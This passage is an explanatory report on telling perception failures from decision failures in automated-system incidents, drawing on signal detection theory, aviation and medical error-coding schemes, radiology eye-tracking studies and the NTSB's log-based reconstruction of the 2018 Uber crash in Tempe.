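# Telling perception failures from decision failures in AI incidents

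## What separates a perception failure from a decision failure

When an automated system causes harm, investigators usually want to know whether the failure was one of perception or decision. In a perception failure, the system does not form a usable representation of the hazard in time. In a decision failure, it forms one in time but still chooses a wrong action. The hazard is the fact that should have changed what the system did, such as a pedestrian in a car's path or a sign that the machine a language model is attacking belongs to a real company.

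A hypothetical crash shows why perception failures and decision failures are hard to tell apart. An automated car is driving at 50 km/h down a wet street at dusk. A man steps out between two parked vans, drops a bag and crouches to pick it up. He is in the lane for three seconds before the car hits him. The car covers about 42 meters in that time, enough room to stop, but it does not slow down. The software may have mistaken the crouching man and his bag for a heap of litter, which would be a perception failure. Or it may have labeled him a pedestrian and placed him correctly in the lane, but kept its speed because its planning software put too much weight on avoiding needless braking, which would be a decision failure. Either failure would leave the same video, speed record and dent in the bumper.

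The two failures need different repairs. If the software misclassified the man as litter, engineers need a better sensor or more training images of crouching people in poor light. Those images won't help if the planner was at fault. The recall would also differ, because a weak detector is dangerous mainly at dusk, while a planner that gives pedestrians too little weight is dangerous at noon as well, in every model that shares it. Responsibility may differ too, since a supplier may have built the detector, while someone inside the car company chose how readily the planner brakes.

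A sensing error helps explain a crash only if the car would have driven differently without it. If a detector places a parked van 20 centimeters too far to the left, for example, the car might still drive just as it would have with the correct position. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) separates sensing mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort.

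### Modular pipelines and end-to-end systems

How much investigators can learn about a failure depends on the system's design. Many driving systems are modular pipelines, in which separate stages pass readable outputs to one another. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes their outputs. The perception module turns sensor data into objects with a class, a position and a speed. The prediction module forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds, the planning module draws a path for the car, and the control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

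An intermediate output is what one stage passes to the next. In the invented crash, a logged output might read "pedestrian, 30 m ahead, in lane" or "debris, 30 m ahead, in lane", and that line would largely show whether perception or decision failed. Investigators of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had such a log.

Readable outputs leave out information. A detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, as Kapse notes, and drops surrounding context that the planner might have needed. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception modules to detection scores that have little to do with planning. So both modules can meet their specifications and the car can still crash because the planner never received information it needed.

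An end-to-end system is a network that developers train as a whole to turn sensor input into a plan or action. Kapse describes an early and very small one, ALVINN, from 1989. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32. These passed through a middle layer of 29 units to 46 outputs that encoded how sharply to turn. For every new image, each of the 29 units computed a number, called its activation. Nobody had assigned the units a meaning, so a log of their activations would contain no line reading "obstacle ahead".

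Many current end-to-end systems keep more structure than that. UniAD, one of the networks in Guan and colleagues' survey, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organized around the final planning objective. An investigator can read object positions out of such a network. These positions show that the network had the information, but not whether its plan depended on it. If a network has no readable parts, the investigator has to infer what it represented, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the activations.

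### The chain from sensor to action

A safe response to a hazard depends on a chain of four links, and a failure at any of them could have caused the invented crash.

| Link | Meaning | The crash, if the chain breaks here | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed | The sensor signal carries a trace of the hazard | Glare wipes the man out of the camera image | Perception |
| Encoded | The hazard is recoverable from the intermediate outputs or activations, whether or not the network uses it | The image shows him, but nothing inside the system distinguishes him from litter | Perception |
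| Used | The encoded hazard has a causal effect on the output | The system encodes a pedestrian and plans exactly as it would for an empty road | Decision |
| Acted on | The effect is strong enough and early enough | The car slows by 5 km/h and hits him | Decision |

In the last two rows the system discounted the hazard, meaning it represented the man but gave him too little weight to change the action as needed. In every row, the classification also depends on when the system represented him. If the label "pedestrian" first appears half a second before impact, the failure is still one of perception, because the system encoded him too late for any planner to stop.

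Prediction failures are hard to place on this chain. Suppose the system correctly detects a man on the curb and forecasts that he will stay there, but he steps out. The system has encoded his position but not the fact that should have changed the plan, that he will be in the lane two seconds later. If the planner responded sensibly to the forecast it received, the two-way division counts this as a perception failure, though it helps engineers to name it separately because the repair lies in a different module. *ROCAS* (2024), a method for finding the root causes of simulated driving accidents, describes a case in which a car running the Apollo 7.0 driving software hit a sedan moving at a speed of 0.98, just below a setting of 0.99 named as the speed threshold for a "still obstacle". ROCAS traced the crash to the prediction module and to that setting.

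Decision failures can also have different causes. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving network that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and distinguishes three causes of an unsafe plan. The network may not represent the hazard. The part that generates the path may be unable to produce a safe response, even when the hazard is known. Or the evidence is present and a safe path is possible, but the evidence has too little influence on the chosen path. Better detection would fix only the first. "Perceives" in the title means that the hazard can be recovered from the network's representation; the paper makes no claim about awareness.

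### Two counterfactual tests

If a system would have acted well given a correct description of the scene, its failure was one of perception. In a pipeline, engineers can test this directly by replacing one stage's output with a correct one and running the later stages. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* with a program that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for the picture, a language model wrote candidate captions from those words, and a reranker chose one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component at a time, and workers then graded the resulting captions. The share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0% with a corrected detector, to 59.3% with a corrected language model and to 73.6% with a corrected reranker. The program's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

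A bad result after a correction does not prove that the original description was sound. In the same experiment, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers struck out the computer, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead.

Driving researchers run the test in simulators, where the true position of every object is available. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds checks and recovery maneuvers to an existing driving network. Replacing the system's description of the scene with the simulator's improved driving further, and the paper concludes that perception was the main remaining bottleneck. This result is an average, so it would not establish the cause of any one crash. *Fail2Drive* (2026) reports a case that points to decision-making instead. A system given the true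 positions of objects still depended on traffic cones to avoid a simulated construction site. When the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained, its driving score fell from 100 to 0.

The other test keeps the system's own description of the situation and checks whether a competent planner would have acted well on it. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) comes close to this. It gives the same planner first the objects a detector found and then the objects actually present, and measures how much the two plans differ. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) reruns simulated crashes with a modified planner to see whether the car could have avoided the collision. The rerun starts shortly before the failure because an earlier start could put the car on an entirely different path.

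The two tests do not always place the fault in the same component. Suppose the detector in the invented crash outputs a probability that the object in the lane is a person. A correct description would put that probability at 100%, and a competent planner would brake at 20% or more.

| Detector's output | The car's own planner | Acts well on a correct description? | Would a competent planner act well on this output? | Label |
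|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Brakes at 80% or more | Yes | No | Perception failure |
| 95% | Never brakes for stationary objects | No | Yes | Decision failure |
| 50% | Brakes at 80% or more | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| 5% | Never brakes for stationary objects | No | No | Undetermined |

With an output of 50%, either repair alone would have saved the man, so the tests give no reason to blame one module over the other. In the bottom row, neither repair would have been enough by itself. Nushi and colleagues warn that when components are entangled, fixing one stage may achieve nothing until someone fixes its neighbor too. Automated analysis has a related problem. When researchers tested *ACAV* (2024), a tool that searches recordings of simulated accidents for causes, on accidents whose faults they had planted, faults in the planning module often set off two or three closely connected causal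 events at once.

The result of the test also depends on what counts as a "competent" planner. If the standard planner brakes only at 60%, the 50% case becomes a plain perception failure, even though the car hasn't changed. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that when any method judges perception by its effect on a plan, the results hold only for the planner used, and scores from different planners are not comparable. Investigators should therefore state what standard of planning they are assuming, and ideally choose it before looking at the log.

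Undetermined cases also occur outside driving. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models factual questions about pictured people, places and species. When a model answered wrongly, they tested whether it could recognize the subject, which required answering yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it passed, they repeated the question with the name included. In 13% to 21% of all picture-question pairs, a model recognized the subject but answered correctly only when the question included the name. Supplying the name corrected the answer even though the model had already shown that it could identify the subject. Earlier work they cite suggests that recognition happens too late in the network's layers for the model to recall the fact. Vo and colleagues call their labels operational and caution that an error need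 not have a single identifiable source.

### Weak evidence or a strict threshold

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human observers and developed signal detection theory to solve it. The theory treats each judgment as a comparison between a noisy quantity of evidence and a threshold. For a car, a hit is a reaction to a real hazard, and a false alarm is a reaction when there is none. Evaluating the car requires both rates, because a car that brakes constantly would never miss a pedestrian. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test that shows people only faces they have seen before, on which someone who remembers nothing and answers "yes" every time gets a perfect score.

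Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two standard formulas:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.645. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the typical evidence with a hazard and the typical evidence without one. The threshold's position, c, is measured from the neutral point midway between the two. When c is positive, the system is biased toward not reacting.

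Take two systems that each react to 60% of hazards.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 60% |
| False alarms | 5% | 0.1% |
| z(hits) | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.645 | −3.090 |
| d′ | 1.90 | 3.34 |
| c | 0.70 | 1.42 |

A and B miss equally often, A because it discriminates poorly and B because its threshold is strict. If B's engineers loosened its threshold until it gave 5% false alarms, as A does, it would react to about 96% of hazards. If A were tightened to B's false-alarm rate, it would react to only about 12%. A new threshold would therefore repair B, though with fifty times as many false alarms, while A needs better evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same issue among factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual reason is that their threshold has shifted, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors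 had instead become worse at telling good items from bad.

An investigator cannot safely attribute a low d′ to perception or a high c to the decision. If hits and false alarms are counted from the car's braking, d′ reflects the whole chain, and a planner that discards good evidence lowers it just as a poor camera does. A distorted percept can also shift c. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, simulated observers of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the direction of the tails at the ends of a line makes it look longer or shorter. The observers applied one fixed cutoff for calling a line long, yet the illusion changed c and left d′ unchanged. A range sensor that placed every object too far away could have the same effect in a car, which would then brake too rarely even with a sensible planner. To locate the fault,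 an investigator has to measure at the intermediate stages as well as at the brakes.

The formulas also assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, investigators can test that assumption with graded responses but not with yes-or-no responses. This is a reason for a car to log its detector's confidence as well as whether it braked.

An incident gives only one trial, a miss, so the hit rate is 0%, its z-score is minus infinity, and there is no false-alarm rate. The textbook corrections do not help, because one common rule would raise the hit rate to 50% and another to 25%. Telling A from B takes many scenes without a hazard. In 20 such scenes, A would give no false alarms about 36% of the time and would look just like B. In 100 such scenes, the chance of A giving at least one false alarm would be more than 99%.

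Investigators can get the missing trials from replays, which run the same model version on the incident's recorded input. If the model draws its plans partly at random, repeated runs yield a rate. A system without randomness returns the same plan every time, so the investigator must vary the scene slightly. Cercola and colleagues did both in simulation. They built 144 scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane and 24 with the obstacle removed, matched in site and motion. They normally sampled six planned paths per scene, for a total of 864 trials with a hazard and 144 without. Because six samples from one scene are not independent, they computed their margins of error by resampling whole sites.

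The resulting rates describe how the system behaves in scenes like the incident. If the car brakes in 95 of 100 replays, the crash was a rare outcome, and investigators still need the logs or activations from the original run to find out what went wrong.

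## How investigators judge what a human operator noticed

No log records what a pilot notices, so when a pilot flies into a mountain, investigators have to infer from recordings, control movements and testimony whether the pilot failed to notice the mountain or saw it and made a bad decision. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades devising categories for such errors and testing whether different people apply them the same way.

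### Three levels of situation awareness

The most commonly cited account of what an operator knows comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Uhlarik and Comerford (2002), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions*, give the example of a pilot approaching dangerous terrain. A pilot who sees the terrain has reached level 1, and one who recognizes the danger has reached level 2. At level 3, the pilot can estimate when the aircraft would hit the terrain and when to turn away.

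All three levels come before the choice of action. If the hazard is that the aircraft will hit a ridge in 40 seconds, a pilot who sees the ridge but does not realize the aircraft will hit it has not represented the hazard. This is a perception failure, even though the pilot saw the ridge.

In *Sources of situation awareness errors in aviation* (1996), Jones and Endsley applied the three levels to 143 incidents from a voluntary aviation reporting system. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (2016), Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues did the same with 200 reports from a German medical system and found a situation awareness error in 163 of them.

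| Share of situation awareness errors | Jones and Endsley, aviation | Schulz and colleagues, anesthesia and critical care |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perceiving | 76.3% | 46.6% |
| Level 2, comprehending | 20.3% | 38.7% |
| Level 3, projecting | 3.4% | 14.7% |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because staffing and training are less standardized in hospitals. They also note that pilots always have the same instruments in front of them, while anesthetists have to seek out information and decide which monitoring is worth the risk to the patient.

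The shares also depend on the coding rules. When a case contained linked errors at several levels, Schulz and colleagues counted only the most basic one, which raises level 1's share. Even with that rule, some cases were ambiguous. An anesthetist might miss a fall in blood pressure because the patient has no arterial line, a tube that allows continuous measurement. This is a level 1 error because the information was unavailable. But someone decided not to insert the line, perhaps because they misunderstood the patient's condition (a level 2 error) or did not foresee the danger (level 3).

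Two experts classified each medical case independently. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether a situation awareness error had occurred, but in only 66.9% on its level. Because raters sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.69 for whether there was an error and 0.48 for the error's level. Schulz and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on finer questions partly to the reports, which seldom contained enough detail.

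### HFACS and agreement between raters

Another widely used scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) developed from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. Its 19 categories cover the operator's actions, the conditions behind them, supervision and the wider organization.

HFACS has three categories for operators' errors. A perceptual error is a wrong response to a false impression, such as a visual illusion or a misjudged altitude. In a decision error, the operator carries out a plan as intended, but the plan does not suit the situation. Skill-based errors occur in actions that need little conscious thought, and include lapses of attention and memory. Despite their names, the categories often don't match the distinction between perception and decision failures.

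| Event | HFACS category | Perception or decision failure? |
|---|---|---|
| A crew busy with a burned-out warning light does not notice that the aircraft is descending into terrain | Skill-based error | Perception |
| A pilot approaching over dark water at night believes the aircraft is higher than it is and descends too far | Perceptual error | Perception |
| A pilot misdiagnoses an emergency and follows the wrong procedure | Decision error | Perception, if the procedure suited the emergency the pilot believed in |
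| A pilot knows that thunderstorms lie ahead and tries to fly through them | Decision error | Decision |

A count of HFACS labels does not show how often operators failed to notice a hazard, because the category "skill-based errors" includes both a crew that never noticed the ground and a pilot who handled the controls clumsily. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reviews earlier work and reports that skill-based errors were the most common unsafe act in most industrial accident analyses.

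Ergai also tested how consistently people use the categories by asking 125 trained coders to classify 95 causal factors from real accident and incident reports. Agreement was acceptable overall but fell below the minimum threshold in five of the 19 categories, including skill-based errors and decision errors. The task was easier than a real investigation because the coders received each causal factor in writing and did not have to find it in the evidence. In the journal version, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded that HFACS is reliable but that training in it could improve.

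Researchers disagree about the wider evidence on HFACS's reliability. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the reviewers had misrepresented three papers on the Defense Department's version. In one of these papers, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 military officers classify information from an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. Burnham argued that overall agreement in the three papers looked good mainly because raters agreed on which codes clearly did not apply.

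The Defense Department's version adds 147 detailed codes. If two raters each choose five codes and have none in common, they still agree on the 137 codes that neither chose. Their agreement would be 93%, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

Shappell replied that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS itself, and that the Defense Department should have cut them back instead of giving up the framework for some accidents. That does not explain the results of *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, which tested the system in military air traffic control and found low agreement on the categories themselves among both controllers and human-factors specialists.

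Newer methods, which map causes across a whole organization, have not solved the problem. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety specialists applied three of these methods to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, in which the car's human operator was distracted. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, so the analysts only had to place them and draw the connections. Agreement was still weak to moderate, both between analysts and between an analyst's first attempt and a second one four weeks later.

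### Eye tracking and missed lung nodules

Researchers can study missed hazards more directly in radiology, because they know where the abnormality is and can record where the radiologist looks. In *Visual scanning, pattern recognition and decision-making in pulmonary nodule detection* (1978), Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that can be a sign of lung cancer. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the radiologists' eyes had rested on them.

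| Eye movements | Label | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| The eye never landed on or near the nodule | Search error | 30% |
| The eye rested there briefly | Recognition error | 25% |
| The eye rested there for longer | Decision error | 45% |

The radiologists had therefore looked at 70% of the nodules they missed. Search and recognition errors correspond to perception failures. A decision error in this scheme means the radiologist noticed the spot but judged it normal tissue. Even that could count as a perception failure if the hazard is defined as "a nodule" rather than "an odd spot".

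Dwell time, the total time the eye rests on a place, is only a proxy for recognition. A radiologist may look at a nodule for two seconds because the rib crossing it is confusing. Attention can also wander while the eyes stay still. And if researchers raise the cutoff between a brief and a long look, they reclassify some decision errors as recognition errors.

Still, later experiments suggest that long looks can indicate where nodules were missed. In one, researchers circled every place where a trainee's eyes had rested for more than a second in total, then showed the trainee the X-ray again. Performance rose by 16%, with no increase in false positives. A second look without circles brought no improvement. The circles helped trainees find nodules they had missed, but this does not prove that they had consciously considered and rejected each one the first time.

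Gaze is better evidence that someone missed an object than that they noticed it, at least for three-dimensional CT scans. In a study described by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists' gaze passed close to the nodule in 990 of 992 correct detections, so a nodule they never looked near was very unlikely to be found. But they also missed many nodules they did look near. At the low end, one radiologist looked near 100 of the 157 nodules in the scans and recognized 47 of those 100, while at the high end, one recognized 103 of 124.

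### "Looked but failed to see" crashes

A driver stops at a junction, checks the road, pulls out and hits a motorcycle that was in plain view. Investigators call this a "looked but failed to see" crash. They usually base the label on what the driver says afterward. Tmejová, Zůvala and Bucsuházy report in *In-depth Crash Causation Analysis of Motorcyclist Crashes* that drivers in such crashes commonly say they looked in the motorcycle's direction but did not see it.

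Witnesses or a camera might confirm that the driver's head turned. The driver's claim not to have seen the motorcycle is much harder to check, and a driver facing blame has a reason to make it. The driver may also have glanced too quickly, seen the motorcycle but forgotten it while checking the other direction, or seen it and misjudged when it would arrive, as people tend to do with small vehicles.

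Laboratory work shows that people can overlook a motorcycle in plain sight. In *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern tested for inattentional blindness, the failure to notice an unexpected object while attending to something else. Participants judged photographs of driving scenes, the last of which contained an added taxi or motorcycle. According to *Inattentional blindness* (2018), a summary of the study, 65% of participants missed the motorcycle and 31% missed the taxi. These results make a driver's claim not to have seen a motorcycle more plausible, but they cannot confirm it, because about a third of participants did notice the motorcycle and judging photographs differs from waiting to pull out into traffic.

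### Combining the evidence

Because each kind of evidence covers only part of the path from hazard to action, investigators combine several.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sight-line reconstruction | When the hazard became visible from the operator's seat | Whether the operator looked |
| Gaze recording | Whether the eyes pointed at the hazard, and for how long | Whether the operator recognized it |
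| Voice recording | That the operator had noticed the hazard by the time they mentioned it | What a silent operator noticed |
| Control inputs | When the operator began to respond | Why an operator did not respond |
| Interview | What the operator remembers expecting and intending | Whether the memory is accurate and the account honest |

Suppose a human had been driving in the invented crash with the crouching man. A sight-line reconstruction shows that the man was visible for the full three seconds, and the car's recorder shows that the driver first touched the brake half a second before impact. If this driver takes about a second to brake after noticing something, they noticed the man about 1.5 seconds before impact, when he was 21 meters away. The car traveled 14 meters before the driver braked, which left seven meters, too short a distance to stop. This points to a perception failure,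 because the driver noticed the man too late.

The man was still 32 meters away 2.3 seconds before impact, far enough for the driver to stop. If a dashboard microphone had recorded the driver saying "there's someone in the road" at that moment, the late braking would instead point to a decision failure. The driver might, for example, have expected the man to move.

Interviews may be the only evidence of what an operator expected, but the operator's memory can change to fit what they learned later. A language model's explanation of its own actions raises a similar problem. Researchers can also re-create an incident and ask people what they notice. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997), air traffic controllers watched re-creations of 14 operational errors and reported what they were aware of. This method can reveal which details controllers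 tend to miss, but someone watching passively may attend to different things from someone directing the traffic. Even the original controller could not repeat the incident under the same conditions, because they would remember how it ended.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. It can affect an investigation from the start, because investigators choose which facts count as the hazard after they know what went wrong. Schulz and colleagues, for instance, identified the critical action in each case and then worked backward to what the person should have known.

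In one of their cases, an anesthesiologist was preparing a patient for emergency surgery. The patient had an old scar from a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, which can be a sign that inserting a breathing tube will be difficult. The anesthesiologist went ahead without seeking more information, and several attempts to insert a tube failed before another physician succeeded. The raters classified this as a failure to project what would happen. But according to the report, the anesthesiologist also felt under pressure. They may have foreseen the difficulty and taken the risk, which would be a decision failure. If the first attempt had succeeded, the scar would probably never have appeared in an incident report.

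Radiologists have a similar problem when they review old X-rays. Up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest X-rays go unreported, although they are visible once someone points them out. A nodule can look obvious to a reviewer who knows where the cancer later appeared, but it may have been one of many faint spots to the original reader.

Error labels can hide this problem. Situational awareness was the most often cited human factor in a US aviation study of 155 reports on helicopter air ambulances, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware*. But Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* argues that "loss of situation awareness" has often become a shortcut for saying that someone was careless or inattentive. An investigator who writes only that a pilot "lost awareness of the terrain" has not explained the crash.

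To reduce hindsight bias, Schulz and colleagues recommend examining what information was available at the time and the conditions the operator was working in. Investigators can also present the evidence in its original order to qualified people who don't know the outcome, and ask them what they would do at each point. If most would also have carried on, the missed warning was probably much less obvious than it looks in the accident report.

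## The 2018 Uber crash: evidence from a fully logged pipeline

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo XC90, and employed a human operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The software was a modular pipeline that logged its intermediate outputs, so investigators could read how it had classified Herzberg at each moment and the path it had predicted for her.

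The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber gave the investigators its data and a playback of the sensor recordings, which they used to build a timeline. They also compared the car's motion in Uber's data with data from Volvo's control modules and found the two consistent. They could not check the classifications this way, because only Uber's system recorded them.

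### What the log recorded

Herzberg was walking from left to right across the road, toward the right-hand lane in which the car was traveling.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Static | None |
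| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None to Herzberg; at 3.6 seconds, plans to slow for a turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around the object, to its right |
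| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Other recordings could have misled investigators who lacked this log. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward video only about two seconds before impact, but lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, had registered her more than three seconds earlier. From the video alone, investigators might have concluded that the road was too dark for the car to detect her. The car also slowed from 72 to 63 km/h because its software had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection, which could look like the start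 of a reaction to her in the speed record.

### Why the software did not predict her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and from a goal that depended on its classification. For example, the software generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Lidar detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as "other". When it reclassified her as a "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, it ignored her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds the label had lasted long enough for a new history to form, and the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Then the label changed again, and the software stopped using that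 history too.

Even when the software had some history to use, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted movement along the lane rather than across it, in line with the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

The label "other" meant an unknown object. The software could not infer where such an object was likely to go, so it assigned no goal and treated the object as stationary. Unless the object was directly in the car's path, the software did not consider it a possible obstacle. This works for a trash can at the roadside, but it meant the car would not respond to an unidentified person walking toward its lane until she was already in it.

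A "pedestrian" label would have helped only partly. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was about 115 meters away. The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB gives no engineering reason for the crosswalk restriction, though it fits a design that inferred goals from the type of object and the layout of the road. Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, operators said they routinely encountered them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

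The reason the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian is less clear. One passage of the final report attributes this to her distance from a crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also reported that the software could recognize pedestrians only near one. But the final report's analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk. The log shows which stage failed, but these accounts don't establish whether a rule or a recognition error produced the wrong labels.

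### Action suppression

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. Herzberg was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds, the plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a procedure known as action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

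If the hazard remained after one second, and the car could still avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. When the second ended in Tempe, the car was less than four meters from Herzberg.

Uber told investigators that it added action suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. In signal detection terms, Uber set a strict threshold for emergency braking and relied on the operator to catch the misses.

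A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have made a fairly small difference. The car was about 22 meters from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 meters, so braking that hard immediately might just have saved her. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the car would have needed 27 meters to stop and would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, which would have kept the impact speed at around 50 km/h.

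The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, slowing the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h.

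### Applying the two counterfactual tests

In this crash, the results of the two counterfactual tests change as the car gets closer to Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Description the planner received | Would Uber's planner act well on a correct description? | Would a competent planner act well on this description? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to about 2.2 | An object standing still or moving along the next lane | Yes, by braking moderately | No, because nothing appears to be in the way | Perception failure |
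| 1.5 | A stationary object partly in the car's path | No, because it could no longer stop within its limits | Only if it braked as well as steered | Depends on the standard of planning |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | No, because it would withhold braking for a pedestrian too | Yes, by braking hard at once | Decision failure |

Radar and lidar detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 meters from the point of collision and could have stopped by braking at about 2.7 m/s², far below the emergency threshold. A correct prediction as late as a little over two seconds before impact would still have allowed the car to stop within its own limits.

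Fixing either classification or prediction could have been enough to correct this perception failure, so the tests do not clearly assign it to one or the other. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the software might have projected Herzberg's path from her speed. If the prediction module had kept her earlier positions, it might have detected that she was crossing even when the label was wrong.

The planner might also be partly at fault for the early seconds if the standard is a very cautious driver. A planner that cautious could slow down for any object near its lane whose classification keeps changing. However, the description Uber's planner received contained no direct sign of a collision.

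By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had mislabeled Herzberg as a bicycle but correctly placed her in the car's path. That was enough to act on, since a competent planner would brake for a person or a bicycle. The perception failure had already created an emergency when Uber's braking rule withheld the response. This decision failure lost a chance to reduce the harm and perhaps to prevent the collision.

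### How the fuller logs changed the picture

Early reports focused mainly on the decision failure. In May 2018, the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* stated that the system had registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact and had later determined that it needed to brake hard. According to Uber, the report added, emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. Fortune (2018) also reported that the system had detected Herzberg but that its automatic braking was disabled. A reader could easily have concluded that the car had recognized a woman in its path for six seconds and failed to stop only because its emergency braking was disabled.

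| | Preliminary report, May 2018 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Classification | Unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle | Vehicle, then repeated changes among other, vehicle and bicycle |
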